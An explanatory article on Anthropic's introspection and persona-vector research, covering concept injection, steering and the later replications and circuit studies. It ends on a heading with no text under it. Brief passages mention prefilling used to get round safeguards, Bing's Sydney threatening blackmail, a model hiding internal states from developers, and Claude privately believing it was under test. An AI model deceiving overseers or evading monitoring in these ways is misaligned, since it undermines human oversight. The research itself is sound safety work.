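# Anthropic's 2025 research on introspection and persona vectors in language models

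## The two studies and the technique they share

In 2025 Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude language models, published two studies of activations, the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. Both studies treat a concept or character trait as a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can measure how strongly a model's activations point in that direction, and can also add the direction to them.

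In the earlier study, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey investigated whether researchers can locate a model's character traits inside it, predict when those traits will shift, and change them. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the work, with Lindsey as their mentor. Anthropic's announcement, *Persona vectors* (1 August 2025), cites some public embarrassments as motivation. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an alter ego named Sydney, which declared love for users and threatened blackmail. For a brief period, xAI's Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler".

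Lindsey wrote the other study alone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* came out in October 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes research on how models work internally, and a paper version, Lindsey (2026), followed. In it, Lindsey tests whether a model can report its own internal states. In *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025), Axios reported Lindsey's view that the models were starting to be introspective, like humans. Lindsey is much more guarded in the abstract, calling the capacity "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

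### Layers, the residual stream and the stages of training

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, define it as the vector at each token position after a layer has added its output to its input. Layers also bring in information from earlier positions, so what the model computes at one token can affect what it computes at a later one. The model uses the vector from the last layer to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

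Both studies are possible because a model's layers pass information on by adding to a shared total. Nothing in the total marks which layer contributed what, so if an experimenter adds numbers to it halfway through the model, the remaining layers process the sum as they would any other.

A model's behaviour comes from training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code, web forum arguments and other documents. Researchers call the result a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare it to an author, because predicting what a character in a story will do next requires some representation of that character's beliefs and aims. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it dialogues between a user and a character named the Assistant, and adjust it so that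 helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Fine-tuning is a broader term for any further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Developers fine-tune during post-training, and outside researchers can also fine-tune a finished assistant.

Any kind of training makes lasting changes to the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it computes activations. Adding a vector to the activations doesn't change the parameters, and the effect stops when the experimenter stops adding it.

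### How a subtraction yields a concept

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations, as lists of raw numbers, are opaque to human readers. A concept such as bread is more likely to be represented by a pattern across the whole list, with some entries a little higher than usual and others a little lower, than by a single entry. Such a pattern is a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and activations vary in how far they point along it. A model need not store concepts this way, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Researchers compute a direction, add it to the model's activations, and check whether the output turns towards the concept.

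To find the direction, they run the model in two conditions that differ in the concept and subtract one average from the other:

vector = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

Each activation can be thought of as a sum of three parts. One reflects the general situation (English grammar, the dialogue format, the fact that somebody has asked a question), one is specific to the prompt, and one is the concept. Averaging over many prompts shrinks the prompt-specific part. Subtracting one condition from the other removes the general part, since both contain it. *SYNC* (2026), a later paper on steering models towards personas, gives the same justification, that the mean difference cancels what a pair of responses has in common.

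In one example, Lindsey obtained an "all caps" vector by recording the model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting those on a control prompt. In the systematic experiments, Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by one of 50 words, recorded the activation just before the reply began, and subtracted the average activation over 100 other words. The persona study compares replies that show a trait with replies that do not.

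Subtraction removes only what the two conditions share, so every difference between them stays in the vector. For example, text in capitals also comes across as loud, and when Lindsey added the "all caps" vector, Claude Opus 4.1's answer related it to loudness or shouting. Lindsey lists among the study's limitations that a vector may carry meanings for the model besides the intended one.

There are other ways to obtain these vectors. *Latent Introspection* (2026) takes many contrasting pairs of prompts and uses principal component analysis to find the main axis along which they differ. It then tests each vector by adding it during ordinary conversation, where the "cat" vector makes the model bring up cats unprompted. *SYNC* also tries training the vector directly while keeping the model's parameters frozen, which requires a training run for each persona.

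Directions of this kind appear surprisingly early in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published its intermediate versions. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. "Evil" reached full strength early, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from the base model also worked on the post-trained assistant, which fits the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training refines a character out of material that pretraining has already supplied.

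### Steering, with invented numbers

Adding the vector back is called steering, and the rule is short:

new activation = old activation + strength × vector

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) applies this rule at every token the model generates. A negative strength subtracts the vector, which pushes the model away from the concept.

This invented example uses two numbers per activation, where a real model has thousands. Suppose two texts about bread produce the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two texts about other things produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives the "bread" vector, (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5.

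A sentence about trains might have the activation (2, −1). We find how far it points along the bread vector, (3, 4), by multiplying the matching entries, adding the products, and dividing by the vector's length, which gives (2 × 3 + (−1) × 4) / 5 = 0.4. Steering with strength 1 adds the bread vector to the activation and produces (2, −1) + (3, 4) = (5, 3), for which the same calculation gives 5.4.

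| Invented activation | Value | Distance along the bread vector |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the bread texts | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| Average of the other texts | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Train sentence, no steering | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| Train sentence, strength 1 | (5, 3) | 5.4 |
| Train sentence, strength 2 | (8, 7) | 10.4 |

The vector has length 5, so each unit of strength moves the activation 5 further along the bread direction. The parts of the activation at right angles to that direction stay the same, so they can still carry information about trains. At strength 2, though, the activation is further along the bread direction than it was for either bread text, and the later layers receive an activation that no text about bread produced.

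Real models break down when steered too strongly. Lindsey found that at high strengths the injected concept dominated Claude's replies, which eventually became garbled. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that quality collapses quickly when the steering direction lies far from what the model normally writes, and that standard measures often miss the collapse. It suggests that the cause may be the usual practice of adding vectors to the residual stream, and cites both Anthropic studies for that practice.

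Strengths from different papers are hard to compare because the vectors differ in length. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoid this problem by expressing the strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer.

### Reading and writing

The distances in the table only measure how active a vector is, while steering changes how active it is. The persona study depends on both. Anthropic reports that the "evil" vector tends to become active before the model gives an evil reply, so measuring it can provide a warning. The researchers also used measurements to pick out training data likely to shift a model's character. They used steering to confirm that each vector produces its trait, and then to suppress traits or keep a model from acquiring them.

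The introspection study mostly involves writing to the model's activations. Lindsey adds a concept to them, a procedure called concept injection, and then asks the model about its own state. One experiment reads the activations instead. Lindsey told the model to think about aquariums while it wrote an unrelated sentence, and measured how closely the activations lined up with the "aquariums" vector. The measure was cosine similarity, which divides the activation's distance along the vector by the activation's length, so that a long activation does not score highly just for being long. The unsteered train sentence scores about 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1.

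Reading a vector can show only that it correlates with a behaviour. Writing it into the model can show that it causes the behaviour, but this puts the model in a condition it never met in training, so it reveals less about how the model works without interference. Reading has since become more pressing for Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into text, which makes it riskier to monitor them by their text alone.

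### Why asking the model does not settle the matter

Injection is useful because a model's own description of its internal states may not be accurate. The training data are full of people describing their thoughts, and a model that learns to predict such text can produce a fluent description whether or not it matches anything happening inside the model. Lindsey calls made-up reports of this kind confabulations.

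Some false claims that models make about themselves are easy to catch because a model obviously has no body or laptop. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model running a vending machine business that told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 model has described running code on its own MacBook Pro. If a model writes that it finds a problem absorbing, that claim may have the same origin, but nothing in the conversation would reveal it.

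A model's accurate description of itself is little proof of introspection. Lindsey notes that a model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

Injection partly addresses the problem because the experimenter chooses the internal state and keeps the wording of the question fixed. If the model only repeats what introspective people tend to say, adding a bread vector should not change its answers. If the answers do change, the activations caused the difference, but this is not enough to show introspection. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation, without recognizing its state until it had said the word.

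The main experiment tests whether the model detects an injected thought, meaning it reports that something was there, and whether it identifies the thought by naming it correctly. A report of an injected thought when none was injected is a false positive. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 both detected and identified the concept in about 20% of trials. Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on the model's state through an internal route, and draws on a representation of that state as the model's own.

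### Where the evidence comes from

Lindsey's experiments used Claude models, whose parameters Anthropic keeps private, so outside researchers cannot repeat them on the same systems and have turned to open-weight models, whose parameters are public. *Latent Introspection* works mainly with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tests a Qwen and a Llama model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looks for the circuits, or connected parts of the network, that carry out the detection. Open models allow this kind of analysis, but a failure in a small model does not necessarily carry over to Claude. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection can simply push small models towards answering "yes" to any question, but acknowledges that larger models may not have this problem. Researchers were still using injected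 "thoughts" in November 2026 to map how far introspection goes, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026).

The trait experiments began on two open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) has since extended the method to 53 traits. These experiments combine steering with training and measure behaviour. A vector that makes a model flatter its users is good evidence about what produces the flattery, but it doesn't show whether the model can report that it is flattering them. Testing that requires experiments like Lindsey's.

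## What the injection experiments on Claude found

Lindsey needed a definition of introspection strict enough to exclude lucky guesses and learned phrases. A model counts as introspectively aware if it can describe some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria:

1. *Accuracy*: the description is true. Models often fail at this, for instance by claiming knowledge they lack or misdescribing how they do a calculation.
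2. *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. *Internality*: the influence runs inside the model and not through text it has already written. If a user has tricked a model into breaking its rules, the model may work this out from its own odd replies, but so could anyone else who read them.
4. *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers internally that it is in the state, before or while it reports it. Turning the state straight into words isn't enough.

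The "love" example shows why the last criterion is needed. The model's report meets the first three criteria, but the model recognizes nothing until it has output the word.

Lindsey admits that the experiments never show a metacognitive representation directly. The indirect evidence comes from asking questions whose answer isn't the injected concept. An urge to say "bread" will produce the word "bread", but it won't by itself produce a "yes" when someone asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought. To answer "yes", the model has to compute something about the urge, even if only that it doesn't fit the context.

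### Detecting an injected thought

In the main experiment, the prompt comes from a self-described interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Injection starts at the line break before this question and continues while the model answers. The experiment used 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and injection strength, with concepts drawn at random from the 50 "Tell me about" vectors.

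Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent and report an injected thought before naming the right concept or a closely related one.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which is about two thirds of the way through the model. The exact figure is uncertain because it represents only 10 successes in 50 trials, and picking the best of many combinations tends to inflate the result. The difference from the control trials is much more certain. With nothing injected, the production models (the versions Anthropic released) gave no false positives in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%.

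The order of the words in a reply matters because a language model reads its own output. Once it has written "amphitheaters" in an answer that has nothing to do with buildings, it can notice the oddity from the text, and its report then fails the internality criterion. This happens, especially when the injection goes into later layers. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and then said that it did detect a thought. Lindsey counted such replies as failures. When the model instead opens by saying that it notices something, the text so far contains no clue, so the cause of the claim must be in the activations.

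The grading was a little looser than the definition, though. Lindsey gave the grader examples of acceptable replies, including "I find myself being drawn to the idea of", followed by the concept. This reply is hard to tell apart from the "love" case, so some of the successes may not meet the metacognitive criterion.

Most trials failed. At low injection strengths, the model usually reported nothing. Sometimes it denied detecting a thought but mentioned the concept anyway, as when an "ocean" injection produced "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept dominated the response. With "vegetables" injected, the model wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

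Even when the model correctly names an injected concept, other parts of its reply may be untrue. Given the "constellations" vector, Opus 4.1 named the concept, then added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared "vividly" in its processing. The experiment can verify that something was there and that it concerned constellations, but not that it was vivid, and Lindsey warns that such details may be confabulated. The same applies to replies in which the model claimed an emotional reaction to an injection.

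Results varied with the concept and the model. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but had some success with famous people, countries, concrete nouns and verbs. Opus 4 performed about as well as Opus 4.1, but among the other Claude models success didn't track general ability closely. Base models often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there, and none had more true detections than false ones. Some "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic trained to avoid refusals, also gave many false positives. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to eliciting the ability. Post-training also clearly affects how readily a model says "yes", so two models may score differently even if they can detect the same things.

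### Duller explanations for the 20%

Injecting the same vectors didn't raise the rate of "yes" answers to 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment or whether the model gets tired. Lindsey asked these questions to test whether the vectors just make the model more agreeable, or less sure of its usual "no".

Whether Opus 4.1 detects an injected vector depends on the vector's direction as well as its size. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best for concept vectors. Random vectors went undetected until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then Opus 4.1 reported detecting them in only 9 of 100 trials.

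Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4, although the reverse of "bread minus the average word" has no obvious meaning. The model then offered words that followed no pattern, including "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the model made up these words but thinks the detection may still have been real. If so, a model can detect an injected vector without being able to identify it.

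A model inclined to talk about bread might answer "yes" only because that is the quickest way to get to the subject. Lindsey therefore changed the last line of the prompt to tell a model that detected nothing to talk about a concept of its choice, so that either answer could lead to bread. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 9 of 50 trials (18%), so this inclination doesn't explain much of the effect.

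The ability looks much weaker when the prompt doesn't explain the experiment. Asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies under injection suggested introspection, one about amphitheaters and one about memories. The 20% baseline means that the lack of false positives under one carefully worded prompt doesn't hold for the model in general. The rise to 42% might mean that the model detected the injection without identifying the concept, or only that a disturbed model gives odder answers.

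Lindsey guesses that the mechanism is a kind of anomaly detector that responds when activations differ from what would be expected in context. It would have to be selective, since the model detects some concepts more easily than others, and its standard of "normal" would have to change with the prompt. It is unclear why training would produce such a detector, because concept injection was not part of any model's training. Later replications and circuit studies have tested how far anomaly detection can explain the results.

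### Telling thoughts from text

An injected "bread" vector might make the model behave as if it had read the word "bread", which would be closer to a hallucination than to a thought. To check, Lindsey gave the model an unrelated sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and injected a concept over exactly those tokens. One prompt asked the model which word it thought about when it read the sentence, and a separate prompt asked it to repeat the sentence.

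For the first question, a grading model picked which of ten words the answer most resembled, so guessing would score 10%. For the second, the reply had to contain the sentence word for word. All the models got both right at rates well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1's best layer was the same as in the detection experiment.

This is weaker evidence of introspection than the detection result. When the model is asked for a word, an injected concept can easily appear in its answer, much as in the "love" example, without the model recognizing anything about its state. The repetition task does show that the concept hasn't overwritten the sentence. Lindsey doesn't find the result very surprising. Attention heads, the parts of a model that fetch information from earlier positions, probably fetch the text in one case and something more abstract in the other, depending on the request.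 The result is also fragile, since removing "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models substantially worse at the task.

### Disowning a word the model never chose

Developers who use Claude through its API have been able to write the start of its reply, which is called prefilling. People also use prefilling to get around a model's safeguards by making the model appear to have already agreed. A model that can tell its own words from words someone else inserted is therefore harder to manipulate, which is one reason training might produce something like introspection.

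Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, then filled in a random word as the model's answer. Lindsey next asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude models usually said it was an accident.

A model could judge whether it had meant to say the planted word "bread" in two ways. It might reread the preceding sentence and work out that "bread" is an unlikely response, which takes no introspection. Or it might check what it had computed earlier, including its prediction of what it was about to say. To distinguish these, Lindsey injected the "bread" vector over the sentence, before the planted answer. Opus 4.1 then became more likely to say that it had meant the word. Injecting a random other concept controlled for the effect of injection itself. Injecting "bread" after the planted answer, over the question about intent, had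 no similar effect, though a general pull towards bread should have worked in either place.

Of the four experiments, this one is closest to ordinary use, because the prompt never mentions injected thoughts. It is less clear what information the model relies on. The vector could represent a plan to say "bread" or only the idea that the sentence has something to do with bread, and either would make the word seem less out of place. Lindsey favours the first interpretation because the vectors come from activations recorded when the model was about to talk about the concept.

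The experiment also shows how self-reports can go wrong. The model took responsibility for a word it hadn't chosen because of a state the experimenter had planted, then invented a reason why the word had come to mind. In the "bread" example, it treated its own explanation as bizarre and backed away from it.

In this experiment, injection worked best at a layer slightly past halfway through the model, and the layer that worked best in the other two injection experiments had no useful effect. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the model has several separate mechanisms for introspection, not a single general one. One possible mechanism for this task is a set of attention heads that compare the word in the reply with the word the model had been about to produce.

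### Thinking about aquariums on request

In the remaining experiment, Lindsey told the model to think about aquariums or another unrelated word while writing a sentence and, for comparison, told it in other runs not to think about the word. This experiment involves no injection and no self-report.

In every model, the word was more active after "think" than after "don't think", though in most models it stayed above baseline even after "don't think". Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums and threatening a punishment for it produced much the same gap as the direct instructions. The gap shrank or disappeared when the prompt only mentioned the word in a positive or negative sentence, such as a claim that aquariums do or don't exist. So the effect depends on the model following an instruction or incentive, not just on the tone of the surrounding words.

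In Opus 4.1 the representation faded to baseline by the last layer, while in the Claude 3 models it was still present there. Lindsey compares the pattern in the older models to a "motor impulse", as if the model were about to say the word, whereas in the newer model the representation stayed silent.

As Lindsey acknowledges, these results need not involve introspective awareness. Three of the four criteria apply to a model's description of its state, and the fourth concerns what explains that description, but in this experiment the model never describes its state. A simple mechanism would be enough to produce the results. Attention heads routinely carry words forward from the prompt, and an instruction to think about a word could mark it as worth carrying. This mechanism presumably developed because it helps models talk about a topic on request. The experiment is therefore better evidence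 that the model can control its internal states than that it knows about them.

### What Lindsey claims, and the limits

Lindsey concludes that current models have some functional introspective awareness, strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but that it is narrow and usually fails. "Functional" means that the claim is about what the model can do and assumes nothing about what, if anything, this is like for the model. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the model had "this one step of meta", meaning that it registered what it was thinking about and didn't just repeat the word. Lindsey could also name "some boring linear algebra mechanism" that would account for every result in the paper, though such an explanation wouldn't mean that the ability isn't real.

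Lindsey does not claim that Claude has human-like self-awareness or subjective experience. He allows that the results might count as evidence of access consciousness, the philosophical term for having information available for reasoning and verbal report. The results have no direct bearing on phenomenal consciousness, which is raw experience. How much introspection matters to consciousness depends on the theory. In higher-order thought theory, metacognitive representations are necessary for consciousness, but the experiments couldn't show these representations directly.

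Lindsey lists four limitations:

- Each experiment used one prompt template or a handful, and the results probably depend on the wording. The "Answer immediately" and "anything unusual" results suggest that this is a serious problem.
- Injection is artificial, so it may misrepresent what the model can do in normal use. This could cut either way. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode".
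- The concept vectors may carry meanings besides the intended one.
- The Claude models differ from one another in many respects at once, which makes it hard to say why some did better. The claim that introspection improves with general ability rests on this comparison, so it is among the weaker ones in the paper.

Nearly all the injected concepts were single words, and Lindsey leaves to future work whether models can recognize injected propositions, preferences or behavioural propensities. Work by Betley and colleagues, which Lindsey cites, found that models fine-tuned to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. That is knowledge of a lasting disposition, and a model's ability to detect an injected concept such as "bread" in its current activations gives little reason to expect it.

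### More transparent models, or better concealment

If models could report their internal states reliably, users could ask a model how it reached an answer, how uncertain it was, or whether its reasoning had flaws, and get a true account. Lindsey told VentureBeat that this is appealing because it is "something anyone can do", without access to activations. But he advised that, for now, "you should not trust models when they tell you about their reasoning."

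The same ability could help a model deceive. A model that recognized that its aims differed from its developers' could report selectively or learn to disguise its internal states. Lindsey considers the benefits significantly greater than these risks, but the paper includes no experiment that would settle the question. If introspection improves, Lindsey expects interpretability research to shift its main focus from analyzing mechanisms to building "lie detectors" that check models' reports about themselves against their internal states.

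Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since developed natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. One model writes a description of an activation, a second reconstructs the activation from the description alone, and the two train together to make the reconstruction match the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because a separate tool produces the descriptions, the result doesn't depend on the audited model being able or willing to describe itself.

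Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. In the team's December 2026 priorities update, Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on these tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

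## Replications, added controls and circuit studies of introspection

Lindsey guessed that an anomaly detector caused Claude's reports of injected thoughts, but had no direct evidence of one. Outside groups have since replicated the detection effect on open-weight models, and Lindsey has worked with a team that looked for the detector. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the effect, mainly because a model that detects only that something is unusual would pass most of the tests.

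### Detection in open-weight models

In *Latent Introspection*, Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues made Lindsey's design stricter. They injected a concept vector only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the opening exchange of a conversation, whose wording they had fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. A "yes" could therefore come only from what the model had stored while processing the earlier text, not from a continuing disturbance or from strange words in its own answer.

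At first, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added to the prompt an explanation of how a transformer can use its earlier internal states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With these additions, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one, so false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Other results suggest that the model did not need accurate information about itself. The researchers scored each prompt by averaging the accuracy on injected and clean trials, so guessing scores 50%. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" scored 68% with no extra text and 84% with meaningless filler. In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative text lowered the score from 75.2% to 37.9%. Because the results depend so much on wording, a failure under one prompt is weak evidence that a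 model lacks the ability.

A model can also compute something that its answers don't show. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations directly into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. The control results were mostly reassuring, since injection barely changed answers to plain factual questions. But it shifted answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts these answers shifted more than the answer to the question about injection.

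### Noticing something without knowing what

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ran the largest replication, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither gave a false positive, but Qwen had only 30 control trials, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 10%. The models named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9% of coherent replies for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

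When the models named the wrong concept, they most often said "apple" (74.8% of the time for Qwen and 21.3% for Llama). Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without access to its content, then guess a stock word. They argue that a detector sensitive to content would produce wrong guesses related to the injected concept. However, they told the grading model to count anything "in the same semantic neighborhood" as correct, which weakens this argument by removing most near misses from the wrong guesses.

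Their other experiments are more convincing:

- They replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the concept word itself. This raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 17.7 points, but detection by at most 11.4.
- They stopped the injection just before Qwen's reply. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers.
- They recorded where in the reply the guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words in, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

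The model probably names the concept because the continuing injection gradually pulls its reply towards it. If the model had identified the concept when it detected the injection, naming it should not depend so heavily on what happens afterwards.

*Latent Introspection* reports seemingly contrary evidence. Qwen2.5-Coder could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine after the researchers had removed the vector. Under the best prompt, it was almost always right when the concept was "programming", but never when it was "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows traces of the injection persist, not that the model recognizes them as traces of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit on their findings.

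### What else a steered model will agree to

Lindsey had shown that injection doesn't make Claude say "yes" to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald asked questions that resembled the original more closely and included its announcement that something would happen on half the trials. At one of the settings where Qwen detected injections well, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Without injection, it always answered the cow question correctly. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question at the same setting, so a readiness to agree with strange claims of this form doesn't explain the whole effect, but it may account for a good part of a raw detection rate.

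They also showed the model a transcript from a different model and asked whether that other model had received an injection. The steered model has no evidence about this, yet at many layers it said "yes" as often as it did about itself. At some early layers, it said "yes" much more often about itself. In an earlier version of the paper, the authors took this gap as evidence of direct access to internal states.

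They have since withdrawn that interpretation. The transcript made the prompt much longer, so they wrote equally long prompts that asked the model about itself, and detection at the early layers fell with those too. The prompt's length, not its subject, seemed to explain the gap. In a further test with a short prompt about another model, "yes" answers became far more common but often stayed below the rate for the model itself. This supports the original interpretation, but they are less confident in it than before because small changes in wording affect the results so much.

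### A strange prompt can pass for an injection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise the most serious objection to the detection experiment. Lindsey's trials are either normal or injected. The claims "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are both true on every injected trial and both false on every normal one. A model that detects only that its state is unusual will therefore score as well as one that detects the alteration, however many trials the experimenter runs.

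To separate the two, they added a condition in which they injected nothing but began the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with X". This makes the model's state unusual through the text alone. They first gave models the original choice between an injected thought and none. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false positives and a fair number of detections, but also labelled many of the prompt-only trials as injections. Gemma-3-27B did so far more often than it detected real ones:

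| What the researchers did to Gemma-3-27B | Answered "no injection" | Answered "injection" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Injected a concept vector | 86.9% | 10.9% |
| Used the obsessive prompt only | 51.5% | 48.5% |

"Injected thought" was arguably a reasonable answer, since it was the closest available description of a prompt that forces a topic on the model. So the researchers added a third option, prompt manipulation. Llama performed near chance and leaned towards "injection", Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Gemma also failed to tell the two manipulations apart.

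The failure is nearly, but not quite, total. Under a second wording of the three-option question, Llama-3.1-70B labeled real injections "injection" 40.2% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 37.6% of the time, so its choice between the two was close to chance. But it answered "injection" on only 17.3% of the prompt-only trials. That difference could mean the model has some information about the source, or only that the vector disturbed it more than the prompt did.

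The injection layer may also matter. The researchers found that each model detected injections most accurately at a layer between 2 and 8, while Lindsey's best layer was about two thirds of the way through Claude. A vector injected at layer 2 passes through almost the whole model along with the text, so it may be harder to distinguish from odd text than one injected later.

Singh and colleagues call the evidence for introspection insufficient, but they don't claim that models cannot introspect. They expect that training could teach models to distinguish the two manipulations. They also accept that a model could monitor its own states without knowing where those states came from, so a model that fails their test may still be monitoring them.

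Passing an injection-detection test wouldn't prove that a model introspects. Singh and colleagues require introspection to be second-order, meaning that the model must represent something about its own representations. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. This rule could detect injections reliably, and its output would depend on the model's internal state, but few people would say that it monitors itself.

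### The circuit behind the "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar, Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model produces its report that a concept has been injected. They injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, mostly at layer 37 of 62, where the model reported an injection in about 39% of trials. They broke the model's computation down into features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can label by the text that triggers them.

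When no vector is injected, a set of features in the later layers, which the researchers call gates, pushes the model towards answering "No". Many gates also respond to ordinary text in which someone answers a question in the negative. An injected vector activates other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection. Hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers exist, each sensitive to its own direction. Some relate to the injected concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is "granite", while others respond to interjections and other informal phrases. Together, the evidence carriers suppress the gates, and once the default "No" is weak enough, the model answers that it detects a thought.

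Several interventions support this account. When the researchers reset the 200 strongest gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gate activity into runs without an injection, the model falsely reported one in up to 25.1% of trials. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Features that push directly towards "Yes" did not matter, so the model reports an injection because its tendency to deny one is suppressed.

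The main gate is most active when nothing is injected and becomes less active when the researchers steer strongly along a concept in either direction. A similar circuit in Claude would explain why Opus 4.1 detected reversed concept vectors about as well as the originals.

Naming the injected concept relies on largely different mechanisms from detecting it. To study naming separately, the researchers started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought. The model then named the concept more accurately as they moved the injection towards the last layers, whereas detection peaked in the middle layers. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that a model can detect an injection without identifying its content.

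### Why a lean towards "yes" does not explain it

Macar and colleagues tested whether the model detects some concept vectors more often only because they point in a direction that makes it say "yes". They divided the concepts into those the model detected often and those it detected rarely, and computed the direction that separates the two groups. They then replaced each often-detected vector's component along that direction with that of a rarely detected one, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. Detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping that component and replacing the rest instead lowered detection to 44.4%. This suggests that the direction explains only part of the difference between the groups, because otherwise the first swap would have removed the whole difference and the second would have had no effect.

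Their other test used pairs of concepts. Subtracting "bread" from "justice" gives the opposite vector to subtracting "justice" from "bread". Both vectors triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts, against 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected ones. If detection depended on a single direction towards "yes", at most one vector in each pair could trigger it. The common direction contributes, but the model also responds to disturbances that don't consistently push it towards "yes".

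### How training creates the ability and hides it

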